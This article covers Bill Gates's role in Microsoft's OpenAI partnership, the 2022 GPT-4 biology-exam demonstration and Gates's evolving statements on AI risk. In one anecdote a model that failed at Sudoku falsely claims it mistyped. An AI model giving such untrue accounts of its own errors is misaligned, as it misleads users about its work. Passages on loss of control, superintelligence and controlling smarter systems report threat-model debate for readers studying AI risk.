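# Bill Gates at Microsoft: his part in the OpenAI partnership and his views on AI risk

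## Gates's advisory role at Microsoft and the first OpenAI deal

Bill Gates, an American software entrepreneur and philanthropist, founded Microsoft with Paul Allen in 1975, led it as chief executive until 2000 and sat on its board for another two decades. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Microsoft became its cloud supplier in 2016 and invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Gates advised the executives who made the investment decision. His public statements about AI changed considerably over the same years. In 2015 he described superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental work, as a worry for some decades ahead. By August 2026, in an interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he was calling AI "the most dangerous tool ever invented".

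### Posts at Microsoft

Gates gave up day-to-day work at Microsoft on June 27, 2008, to spend more time at his foundation, but remained chairman until February 4, 2014, when Satya Nadella became chief executive. Microsoft (2014) announced at the same time that Gates would take a new role on the board, "Founder and Technology Advisor", and would give the company more of his time, helping Nadella shape technology and product direction. According to Bekker (2018), Gates pledged over a third of his time to the product groups and was "still at it" four years later, although the role had mostly dropped out of the news.

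Gates left the board on March 13, 2020. Microsoft (2020) said that he would continue as technology adviser to Nadella and other leaders, and TechCentral's *It’s truly the end of the old Microsoft* (2020) listed artificial intelligence among his subjects, along with productivity software and health-care technology. Gates spoke of helping to "shape the vision". But Vanian (2020), in *Bill Gates cuts formal ties with Microsoft*, wrote that Gates had no formal role for the first time since 1975 and that his advice was unlikely to extend to major strategic decisions. As an adviser he had no vote, so his influence from then on depended on Nadella's wish to hear from him.

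Nadella evidently did want Gates's advice. In early 2023 Gates said he spent about 10% of his time meeting Microsoft teams about their product plans (Mollman, 2023). Around then The Information found him on Microsoft's internal chart of more than 160 top managers, though not as an employee. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, said the chart covers anyone "who needs access to resources" and that Gates's role had not changed in recent years. Two years later Gates estimated the share of his time at "maybe 15%" in a Wall Street Journal interview, which Davis (2025) summarised in *I Love Doing Product Reviews*. Gates said of the product reviews that Nadella "brings me in to do that". GeekWire, which interviewed him for the company's fiftieth anniversary in 2025, also described him as a part-time adviser who met Nadella and the technical teams regularly. Gates said he brainstormed with the product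 groups to try to keep Microsoft in the lead, including on AI for writing software and for drug discovery.

It is unclear whether Gates still advises Microsoft in 2026. The New York Times interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran in August 2026 mentions only that he left the board in 2020. GeekWire, which spoke to him the same month, described him as Microsoft's co-founder and the Gates Foundation's chair and did not mention an advisory role. These omissions are weak evidence of whether the arrangement has ended or continues.

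### Early remarks on AI risk

Gates's first widely noticed comment on superintelligence came on January 28, 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. A user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could offer protection. Gates ignored the part about encryption. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* reproduced his answer about the threat: "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence."

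Gates expected that machines would at first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which "should be positive if we manage it well". A few decades after that, he thought, their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He said that he agreed with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) reports that Musk had donated $10 million to research on the cautious development of AI.

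Days before Gates voiced his concern about AI on Reddit, Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research arm, had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed any great risk. The Week's *Bill Gates* contrasted the two views at the time. Gates was then a director of Microsoft and its technology adviser, so both views were present inside the company before it had any dealings with OpenAI. He repeated his agreement with Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking in another Reddit session in March 2016, which *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) covered.

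In a joint interview with Nadella in September 2017, Gates disagreed with Musk that losing control of AI was an imminent problem. This was consistent with his earlier Reddit answer, which had put the danger decades away. Gates had agreed with Musk that the problem was real, but had never shared Musk's sense of how soon it would arrive. He eventually changed his mind about the timing.

In June 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Musk a plan for the AI laboratory that became OpenAI. He proposed that five people govern it: Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. The email is good evidence that Altman respected Gates, but it doesn't show that Gates had agreed to anything. When OpenAI opened that December, its co-chairs were Musk and Altman.

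### From cloud customer to investment

Much of what is known about the deal comes from litigation. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many of them made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side chose the latest batch of exhibits to support his claims, so the record is incomplete.

Microsoft's leaders learned of OpenAI's founding from the announcement. "Did we get called to participate?" Nadella wrote to his team on December 12, 2015, after seeing Amazon Web Services, the main rival of Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, among the donors. Amazon was supplying OpenAI with $50 million of computing in return for $10 million in committed funds, under a contract due for renewal in September 2016. Nadella approached Altman. By late August, Altman told Musk he had negotiated $50 million of computing from Microsoft over three years, and the two organisations announced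 a partnership in November.

Business Insider reported that Gates's own contacts with OpenAI date back to 2016. Neowin's *Bill Gates is reportedly still very involved at Microsoft after his departure* pointed out that the report relied on unnamed sources. The claim may well be true, but in GeekWire's account of the 2016 negotiation, Nadella approached Altman, and Gates is not mentioned.

The partnership nearly lapsed. In mid-2017 Musk and then Altman asked Microsoft for far more computing power, about 10,000 servers, to train a system that could beat the best human players at the video game Dota 2. Microsoft's cloud executives balked at the cost, and OpenAI took the project to Google. By January 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips on which AI models run). Harry Shum, who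 led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough.

Also in 2017, Gates sent Nadella and other top executives a memo about AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks for a user across different applications. Business Insider reported on the memo, and Windows Central and others repeated its reporting. NextDraft's *Commands Performance* quoted the memo's forecast that agents would "upend the software industry" and added that Microsoft formed its partnership with OpenAI shortly afterwards. But the two companies had announced their partnership in November 2016, before the memo, and Microsoft mostly turned OpenAI down in the months after the memo. The quotation also needs some care, because Gates used the same words in a public essay on agents in November 2023. He had long been interested in agents, which he described in his 1995 book *The Road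 Ahead*, and the memo fits that interest better than it fits a plan to back one laboratory.

Microsoft changed course in 2019, and an email exchange from that year connects Gates to the discussion. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), dated June 12, later became public, with long redactions, in the antitrust case against Google. Scott opened the exchange by admitting to Nadella and Gates that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and of Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, while they competed at getting machines to play games. "That was a mistake," he wrote. The laboratories had since used the infrastructure from that work for language models, and Microsoft could not easily copy the results.

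Scott's example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Microsoft had the template for the model but still needed about six months to train its own version, because its infrastructure was not up to the task. Google had already had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, and it used the year's lead to put the model into products and move on to larger ones. Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on a question-answering measure that Microsoft tracked, and Scott found the auto-complete in Gmail "scarily good". He thought Microsoft had very smart people in its search, vision and speech teams, but that the core deep-learning groups inside those teams were very small and their ambitions constrained. He considered the company "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine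 learning.

Nadella replied to Scott the same day and copied Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. He called the message a "very good email" that explained why he wanted the deal and why Microsoft would then make sure its infrastructure staff delivered. Gates was not a recipient of the reply, and he wrote none of the legible text.

In a deposition quoted by GeekWire, Nadella testified that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". Gates thought Microsoft should build its AI in-house and not stake so much on OpenAI. Scott's email seems to be a response to that view, since a company that needs six months to reproduce a rival's model is poorly placed to build its AI alone, but the redactions make it impossible to be sure. Nadella said that he and Scott eventually drove the decision, having concluded that OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

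In July 2019 the companies announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option for a second billion. Microsoft received exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology. The money went into a new "capped-profit" company under the OpenAI nonprofit. This company could pay investors a return up to a fixed limit. Microsoft contributed 85% of the capital from limited partners, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions such as a merger or a change of structure.

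Nadella has since described Gates's advice more bluntly, recalling that Gates told him, "Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars," according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*. Gates was doubtful because of OpenAI's nonprofit structure, which Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI* also gives as his main reason. Hood was less troubled by that structure in 2019. She wrote that the cap on profits was larger than 90% of public companies, so it hardly constrained anyone, and that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure.

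Gates's two reported objections are compatible, since he could doubt that a nonprofit would ever return the money and also think Microsoft should do the work itself. The public knows of both through Nadella, who has an interest in how people remember an investment that paid off. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, based on OpenAI's $500 billion valuation.

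### Business Insider's account of his influence

In April 2024 Business Insider described a much more powerful Gates, citing current and former Microsoft executives whom Quartz's summary did not name. One said Nadella and the senior leadership "lean on Gates very significantly" and seek his opinion whenever they make a major change. Others said he reviewed products, helped recruit senior executives, had courted OpenAI and Altman since 2016, and was responsible for brokering the partnership. A person familiar with the matter called Altman and Gates good friends and said OpenAI took Gates's opinion seriously.

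Microsoft rejected the story. Shaw said the picture of Gates "pulling strings" was "fundamentally inaccurate and at odds with reality", as quoted in Laptop Mag's *Bill Gates isn't the conductor driving the Microsoft AI train*. A company spokesperson went further, telling Business Insider in a statement Davis repeats, "Bill is not at Microsoft and not involved here." That second denial is hard to believe, because Microsoft had announced in 2020 that Gates would stay on as technology adviser, Shaw had said the role was unchanged, and nine months after the denial Gates was talking about product reviews that took up maybe 15% of his time.

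Gates's own statements support the account of his product reviews and regular access to Nadella. The 2019 email and Nadella's testimony also confirm that Microsoft's leaders consulted him on at least one very large decision. They do not show that he was consulted on every major change, and the claims about recruitment and the friendship with Altman still rest on anonymous sources.

The claim that Gates brokered the partnership is the weakest. He could have made introductions in 2016 and still disliked the price in 2019. But when he was consulted on the investment that tied the two companies together, he argued for a different course, and Nadella and Scott overruled him. Nadella's testimony on this is not just hindsight, because in a June 2019 email he already described the deal as something he wanted.

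Less is known about his advice on the later rounds. GeekWire's account of the 2021 and 2023 investments does not mention him, but OpenAI's leaders demonstrated their next model to him at his house before the 2023 investment closed.

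## The GPT-4 demonstration of 2022

Gates doubted OpenAI's technology as well as its nonprofit structure. A large language model learns by predicting the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. Gates did not believe this could give a machine usable knowledge, the kind that lets a person who has read a biology book pass a test and perhaps create new medicines. He had visited OpenAI soon after its founding and seen GPT-2, an early language model, along with a robot arm and the program that played Dota. In a 2025 episode of Microsoft Research's podcast, he recalled that even GPT-3, the 2020 model, had not persuaded him.

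Gates described his technical reason for this to the Forbes journalist Alex Konrad in February 2023. He had told Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever that the models would reach a limit without explicit symbolic logic and an explicit representation of knowledge, meaning facts and rules in a form that programmers can inspect. As a young programmer, he had written random sentence generators that put words into a noun-verb-object template and occasionally produced something funny. He thought the language models were similar to those programs. OpenAI's researchers argued that new abilities emerged as the models grew.

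### The challenge

In June 2022 Gates challenged OpenAI to get its model to pass the AP Biology exam, a US test of first-year college biology that high-school students take, scored from 1 to 5. In his essay of March 21, 2023, *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates wrote that he picked this exam because it requires critical thinking about biology as well as factual knowledge. He also required the model to answer questions that OpenAI had not specifically trained it on. He told Konrad that if the model passed, he would accept that it could represent things "in a deeply abstract form", beyond mere statistics.

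Gates thought the challenge would take OpenAI two or three years. In the essay, he said he set it because he was "so excited about their work". He sounded less excited five months later in *Episode 02* (2023) of his podcast, Unconfuse Me with Bill Gates, where he recalled calling the model "kind of an idiot savant" and telling OpenAI he would pay no attention until it scored a 5. He thought this would give him three years to work on HIV and malaria. The podcast account is probably closer to his mood at the time. Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024) previewed a conversation in which he also told Altman that he had been "very skeptical".

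OpenAI then looked for biology questions. Gates's guest on that podcast episode was Sal Khan, who runs Khan Academy, an online teaching nonprofit with a large library of AP Biology material. Khan said OpenAI contacted him when it was a couple of weeks from having the first training of its new model. Its staff wanted the model to be really good at AP Biology and asked to use the library to "either evaluate or train". Khan did not say which of the two OpenAI did. Using the library for evaluation would have been harmless, but training on it would have weakened the test as Gates had set it.

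### The results

Gates said the demonstration took place at his house in September 2022. OpenAI's team gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions from the AP Biology exam, and it got 59 right. It then answered six open-ended questions, and Gates called its answers outstanding. An outside expert scored the whole test and gave it a 5, the highest possible score.

The group then asked GPT-4 what to say to a father with a sick child, a question unrelated to science. Gates thought the reply was probably better than most people in the room would have given. He wrote that he knew he had just seen the most important advance since the graphical user interface, the windows-and-icons style of computing he first saw in 1980.

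A score of 59 out of 60 is 98.3%. With four options per question, someone guessing would expect to get 15 right, or 25%. Of the 4^60 ways to fill in the answer sheet, 180 contain exactly one mistake and one contains none, so the chance of guessing at least 59 correctly is 181/4^60, or about 1 in 7 × 10^33.

The overall grade, a 5, is less extraordinary. It is the top score, and Gates equated it with an A or A+ in a college course, but about 15% of students who take AP Biology get a 5. The grade also depended partly on the open answers, and Gates did not report their marks or name the expert who graded them.

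### OpenAI's own test and the training data

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, a week before Gates's essay. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also lists a 5 in AP Biology. The model got 58 of 60 multiple-choice questions right (96.7%) and earned 85.3% of the marks on six open questions. This was a separate test from the one Gates watched, run about half a year later on versions of the model from February and March 2023. The version without the final tuning on human feedback got 59 of the 60 multiple-choice questions right (98.3%), the same score as in the demonstration Gates watched. The match may be a coincidence, since OpenAI did not say whether the two exams were the same.

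GPT-3.5, the older model on which ChatGPT first ran, scored a 4. In his essay, Gates described the challenge as passing the exam, which GPT-3.5 could also have done, since colleges commonly treat a 3 as a pass. Of the two models, only GPT-4 met the stricter challenge he described on his podcast, a score of 5.

A more serious worry is that the model might have seen the questions before. Language models train on internet text that includes old exams and study guides, so GPT-4 could have memorised answers instead of working them out. OpenAI wrote that it did no specific training for the exams in its report, and it searched the training data for the questions. It removed spaces and symbols from the questions and the training data, took three random 50-character strings from each question and looked for exact matches. In AP Biology, one of the 60 multiple-choice questions matched, and none of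 the six open questions did. Without the matching question, the multiple-choice score was 96.6%, practically unchanged.

This search could catch copies but not paraphrases, since a small difference in wording is enough to hide a match. OpenAI acknowledged this, and also that it had not checked the much smaller data set used for the final tuning. The open-ended questions are less likely to have been in the training data, because they came from the 2022 exam and nearly all of that data was from September 2021 or earlier.

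Outsiders could not repeat the check because, as *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) pointed out, OpenAI had not released its exam data. The paper also cited evidence from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on material from its training data. In the paper's own trial on a university algorithms exam, GPT-4 earned 24 of 40 points, level with the average student and 3.5 points above GPT-3.5.

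Memorised questions probably do not explain the AP Biology result. In the same report, OpenAI's search for exam questions in GPT-4's training data flagged all three AP English Literature essay prompts, yet GPT-4 earned only 39% of the marks on them. But the search covered the exams in the report, and nobody has published a comparable check of the questions used that evening at Gates's house. Khan's story also does not make clear how OpenAI prepared for them.

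### What the exam could show about understanding

If all 60 questions were new to the model, it would have had to apply facts from its training to new situations, which a program that fills in sentence templates cannot do. That would be good evidence against Gates's earlier view that such a system would first need explicit knowledge representation. It would be weaker evidence that the model understood biology as a student does.

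The early GPT-4 answered biology exam questions well but was not reliable at other things that a student who scores a 5 in biology can do, such as simple arithmetic and noticing when an answer makes no sense. An exam tests only a small part of what a student can do, and examiners assume the rest. Gates recalled on Microsoft Research's podcast that the guests were so impressed by the model's other answers that they at first thought they must be wrong about the one it missed. It had missed that question because it was weak in mathematics. He also liked to tell how the model failed at Sudoku and, when someone pointed out the error, replied that it must have mistyped.

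*Creating Large Language Model Resistant Exams* (2023) describes a biology problem that GPT-4 got wrong in all ten attempts and solved only when the prompt supplied the correct intermediate steps. This was one problem in a paper about writing exams that defeat such models, so it does not outweigh a 5 on the full AP exam. It does show that the model's competence in biology had gaps that the AP result would not suggest. Sébastien Bubeck, a former Microsoft researcher now at OpenAI, made a similar point about the US medical licensing exam on the podcast with Gates. He called it a great test for people but not for an AI, because it does not contain the right questions.

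Khan's informal questioning was in some ways more revealing than the score, because someone who had only memorised an answer key could not have done what he asked. When OpenAI showed him the model answering an AP Biology question, he asked it to explain why the answer was right and the other options were wrong, and to write ten more questions like it. It did all three, and he thought the new questions were pretty good. The question about the sick child also went beyond the exam, but it had no marking scheme, and the only published verdict on the answer is Gates's.

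Gates had first spoken of knowledge that could lead to new medicines, which AP Biology does not test. He seems to have accepted the distinction, since he told Konrad in February 2023 that the technology was not "anywhere close to doing scientific invention", though he thought it might be in five or ten years.

### Conflicting accounts of the evening

The most detailed description of the dinner by someone other than Gates comes from *An Inflection Point*, an unpublished book by Nadella and Marco Iansiti of Harvard Business School. They were working on it in 2023, and part of it became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The journalist Alex Heath (2026) went through the exhibits for the newsletter Sources in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, which The Verge republished as *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*.

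Nadella and Iansiti's book dates the dinner to Wednesday, August 24, 2022. Gates wrote "September" in his essay and said "early September" on his podcast, where he also recalled that Altman and Brockman had contacted him in late August to propose a visit. Business Insider's coverage of that episode dated the demonstration to August. In 2025 Gates said it came about six months after his challenge, which would mean December, but this is almost certainly a slip. The book's date is the most precise and gives the correct weekday, but Gates's two accounts from 2023 agree with each other. The published evidence narrows the date only to late August or early September.

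The guest lists differ too. Gates remembered about thirty people. In the book, Nadella suggested the gathering, Altman gave the demonstration, and the guests included Kevin Scott and "a handful of top researchers". Gates's essay mentions only the OpenAI team and unnamed others. These versions can all be true, since OpenAI may have brought a large group and Nadella may have suggested the dinner before Altman and Brockman called.

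The model Gates saw was more likely an early GPT-4 than ChatGPT, though accounts differ. He called it GPT in the essay and "an early version of GPT-4" on Microsoft Research's podcast, while Nadella and Iansiti described "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4". In August 2026, the New York Times interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer described a demonstration of what would soon become ChatGPT, and Gates said that month that he "was shocked by ChatGPT", according to GeekWire's *Bill Gates in his own words*. But the ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2022 ran on GPT-3.5, and Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, testified that the company had shown GPT-4 to its board that same summer.

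The accounts agree that Gates had been skeptical. Nadella and Iansiti wrote that he had long wanted a capable AI assistant but had "voiced his skepticism about this particular approach".

### Whether the demonstration moved Microsoft

Nadella was already committed months before the dinner, so Gates's change of mind does not appear to have led to Microsoft's largest investment in OpenAI, which followed in January 2023. In April 2022 Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had brought in Microsoft, then a small supplier, to provide the operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the better business. According to GeekWire, which covered Nadella's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026, he wrote the email as Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion more.

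Musk's lawyers said negotiations over the $10 billion began in the summer of 2022, which is too vague to show whether they started before or after the dinner. Nadella's email, however, came about two months before Gates set the challenge. The lawyers also said OpenAI had to generate $100 million in revenue to secure the money. ChatGPT then became an instant hit in November, and Nadella pressed Altman for a paid version. Either the revenue condition or ChatGPT's success could have influenced the final deal at least as much as the biology exam.

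Musk's lawyers, in a filing that Heath quoted, said the January 2023 agreement would give Microsoft 49% of OpenAI's profits, up to a limit of six times its new investment. The limit would then rise by 20% a year. A memo to Microsoft's board that month projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. The limits on Microsoft's three investments add up to the same amount: $20 billion on the first $1 billion, $12 billion on the next $2 billion and $60 billion on the last $10 billion. The projection therefore looks like the most Microsoft could earn before the annual increases. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

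He called the investment a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so its own AI teams had to go without scarce computing power. Gates had warned against this kind of dependence in 2019. By the book's account, Nadella suggested that Gates see the new model, which looks more like a chief executive persuading a doubtful adviser than an adviser persuading him. Gates's approval may have made the decision more comfortable, but neither the email nor the reported testimony gives it as a reason.

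The demonstration had a clearer effect on Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher who had spent a year trying to prove that models of this type could never reason. He brought an example problem to a meeting with Gates and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research. Gates mentioned that OpenAI had recently shown him a new model at his house and suggested trying the problem on it. The model solved it on the spot, which Bubeck says changed his life. He went on to co-write *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a widely discussed study of GPT-4. But Lee was already recruiting researchers for a secret project on the model, and Bubeck was his first choice, so Bubeck would probably have encountered it soon anyway.

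## The essays and the extinction statement of 2023

Gates opened *The Age of AI has Begun*, the essay he posted on March 21, 2023, with the two demonstrations that had most impressed him: the graphical user interface in 1980 and then the biology exam. He then claimed that AI was as fundamental as the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile phone, and that whole industries would reorganise around it.

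Much of the essay is about who would benefit from AI. Gates did not expect the market alone to serve the poorest, so he wanted governments and philanthropies to pay for the uses he cared about most. About 5 million children under five were dying each year, half as many as two decades earlier and nearly all in poor countries. AI could take over health workers' paperwork, help patients judge whether they needed treatment, and let people with minimal training use ultrasound machines. It would also speed up drug design, which he wanted the Gates Foundation to steer towards AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In education, he admitted that computers had so far done little for students' results. He expected that to change within five to ten years, with software that adapts to a student's interests and detects when their attention is flagging.

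In a short passage on risk, Gates thought developers would largely fix the models' factual and mathematical errors in less than two years. He named "humans armed with AI" as a threat and wrote that governments should work with companies to limit it, without saying how. He also considered loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. He wrote that a machine could possibly decide that humans are a threat or stop caring about them, "but this problem is no more urgent today" than before the advances of the previous few months.

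Gates expected superintelligence to arrive, perhaps in a decade or perhaps in a century. Signals travel about 100,000 times faster in a silicon chip than in the brain, so a learning algorithm as general as the brain's would run far faster on a computer, with no practical limit on memory. Such systems would probably be able to set their own goals. Gates asked whether people should try to prevent anyone from ever building them, but did not answer. He recommended three books that had influenced him: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Jeff Hawkins's *A Thousand Brains*.

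His judgement about urgency depended on a distinction between AI built for one purpose and artificial general intelligence, which could learn any task. He put ChatGPT in the first group. That fits poorly with the demonstration at his house, where one model handled both biology and a personal question. The model had also passed the exam years sooner than he expected. That error gave him some reason to bring other dates forward, but his range still included the "few decades" he had given in 2015. In his favour, GPT-4 did not control anything in the physical world or set its own goals, and he gave both as reasons for thinking that strong AI was not much closer.

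### The call for a pause

Days later an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Tegmark, whose book Gates had just recommended, helped write the letter, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023).

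Gates responded in early April in a Reuters interview, published as Rigby's *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won’t ‘solve challenges’*. "I don’t think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges," he said. He said he did not understand who was supposed to stop, whether every country would agree, "and why to stop". The first two points are about enforcement, and the last, which he did not develop, is a doubt about whether the danger justified a pause at all.

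In May, Gates made the enforcement point more strongly in an interview with ABC, covered by Bove (2023) in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research*. He argued that a pause that bound only the "good guys" would let others get ahead, and that they might then use AI for cyberattacks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, declined to sign the call for a pause for a similar reason. He said people in China would carry on and nobody could easily check.

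The strength of this argument depended on how close the rivals were. If they trailed by more than six months, the leaders could have paused and still been ahead. Bove reported that the Chinese company Baidu had disappointed investors with its AI product in March, and that censorship laws limited the data available to some Chinese developers. This suggests that the leaders were ahead, but not by how much. Gates also did not say who the good guys were, though they presumably included Microsoft and OpenAI, which would both have had to pause.

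Musk was ruder, writing in response to one of Gates's earlier essays that Gates's understanding of AI had been limited in their early meetings and "Still is" (Pringle, 2023, *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*).

### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other society-wide dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. The organisers wanted to show how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously.

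Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists Gates under "Other Notable Figures" with the affiliation Gates Ventures, his private office, rather than Microsoft or the Gates Foundation. It is unclear whether he signed on the first day, because the launch announcement, Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), names many prominent signatories but not him. He had signed by July 11, when Time magazine mentioned his signature.

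The signatories from OpenAI included Altman, Sutskever, the chief technology officer Mira Murati, and the co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba. Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft also signed. Scott had argued for the OpenAI investment in 2019, and Horvitz was by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Horvitz's signature is more surprising than Scott's, because in 2015 he had said he did not think people would lose control of AI. Gates had disagreed with that view the same year, so signing was less of a change in position for him.

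### Five risks and their remedies

On July 11 Gates published *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, his longest treatment of the subject that year. He began with deepfakes, fake audio and video generated by AI. A parent might get a ransom demand in a child's voice, or a fake video of a candidate robbing a bank might spread on the morning of an election. Gates thought people would learn to distrust such material, as they had learned to distrust emails from supposed Nigerian princes asking for credit card numbers. Intel and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were working on detection tools, and he wanted the law to settle which deepfakes are legal and how to label them. He expected forgers and detectors to keep overtaking each other. In his election example, though, detecting the fake several hours later would be too late for people who had already voted.

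Hackers find flaws in software by laborious trial and error. AI would speed up their search and help them write phishing messages tailored to the victim. Gates wanted government and company security teams to have the latest tools so that they could find and fix the flaws first, which he saw as another reason not to pause development. He also feared that governments would race each other to build AI cyberweapons, and wrote that they should consider a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He mentioned, too, people who would use AI to design nuclear weapons or bioterror attacks. This is the gravest near-term danger in the essay, but he proposed no specific remedy and said only that efforts to stop such people must keep pace.

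Gates thought AI's effect on jobs would be as big as the personal computer's but less dramatic than the Industrial Revolution's. He thought governments and businesses would have to retrain and support workers.

Gates was optimistic that developers could teach models to tell fact from fiction, and disagreed with researchers who considered fabrication inherent in the technology. To reduce bias, he suggested building human values and higher-level reasoning into the models, hiring designers from diverse backgrounds, and warning users to check the output. He attributed both faults to the way a model searches for chunks of text often associated with the words in a question. This is misleading, since a model like GPT-4 calculates each next word from its parameters rather than looking up passages. His explanation also seems hard to reconcile with his conclusion from the biology exam that the model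 had gone beyond mere statistics.

Finally, Gates addressed the worry that students might let AI do their writing and never learn to do it themselves. He pointed to Cherie Shields, an English teacher whose students used ChatGPT for outlines and feedback, and suggested that classes check the facts in AI-generated articles. He conceded that educational software mostly served students who were already motivated, which could widen the achievement gap until developers solved the problem.

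In the Time article *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, Henshall (2023) noted that Gates had not discussed the workers in Kenya whom the contractor Sama paid less than $2 an hour to do work for OpenAI, or the lawsuits over training data, such as the one the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors had brought against Meta and OpenAI. Henshall also pointed out that Gates had a lot at stake in AI, since he still owned part of Microsoft. His opposition to a pause suited Microsoft, although a global inspection body might well have constrained the company.

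### The argument from precedent

Gates called past success "the best reason to believe that we can manage the risks". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Earlier technologies, from cars to the internet, brought new dangers, and many of AI's problems resemble them.
2. People brought those dangers under control with laws, safety standards and new habits, and ended up better off without banning the technology.
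3. AI can help with many of the problems it causes.
4. So people can probably manage AI's risks too, provided they move fast.

The conclusion follows only if AI shares whatever made the older technologies controllable. Cars were controllable partly because their accidents were frequent and small. Regulators could learn from one crash before the next, and they did not have to act quickly. US federal law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. The comparison works well for scams, invented hotels and copied homework, which are also frequent and small. It fails for any accident so large that there is no chance to try again. East Oregonian's *Bill Gates Addresses AI’s ‘Terminator’ Scenario* made a different objection, that seat-belt laws work without needing the car to agree to them.

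Nuclear weapons are closer in scale. Gates credited the nonproliferation regime with preventing all-out nuclear war, but that regime mainly limits how many countries have the bomb. Deterrence between countries that already had it, and some luck, may have mattered as much. Inspectors can also look for enrichment plants and nuclear material, but AI is much easier to develop in secret, as Hinton told The New York Times that spring. Gates had asked whether every country would agree to a pause, and the same question applies to an AI agency modeled on the atomic one.

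Gates hoped to avoid the kind of disruption that the decline of manufacturing jobs had caused in the United States. That precedent counts against his argument, because American society failed to manage a transition it could see coming.

The third premise is plausible where defenders have tools as good as the attackers' and time to use them. It is less plausible when the risk is losing control of AI. OpenAI had just announced a "superalignment" team to develop AI that would help people control systems much smarter than themselves, which only works if the helper is trustworthy. Hinton, quoted by Fortune (2024), said he knew of no "more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent things". If he is right, the history Gates relied on contains no precedent for controlling such systems. By August 2026, Gates was arguing that AI would be more consequential than virtually any earlier technological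 change, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

### "Extinction" and "manageable"

The limits Gates set on his July essay mostly explain how he could call the risks of AI manageable within weeks of signing a warning about extinction. He restricted the essay to "the risks that are already present or soon will be" and wrote that he was not dealing with AI that can learn any subject or task. Whether that AI took a decade or a century to arrive, he wrote, society would face "profound questions", including what to do if a super AI's goals conflicted with humanity's, but thinking about them "should not come at the expense of the more immediate ones". The word "manageable" therefore applies to the five risks he discussed. Even without that limit, the essay would not contradict the warning, because people make nuclear war a priority in the belief that they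 can do something about it.

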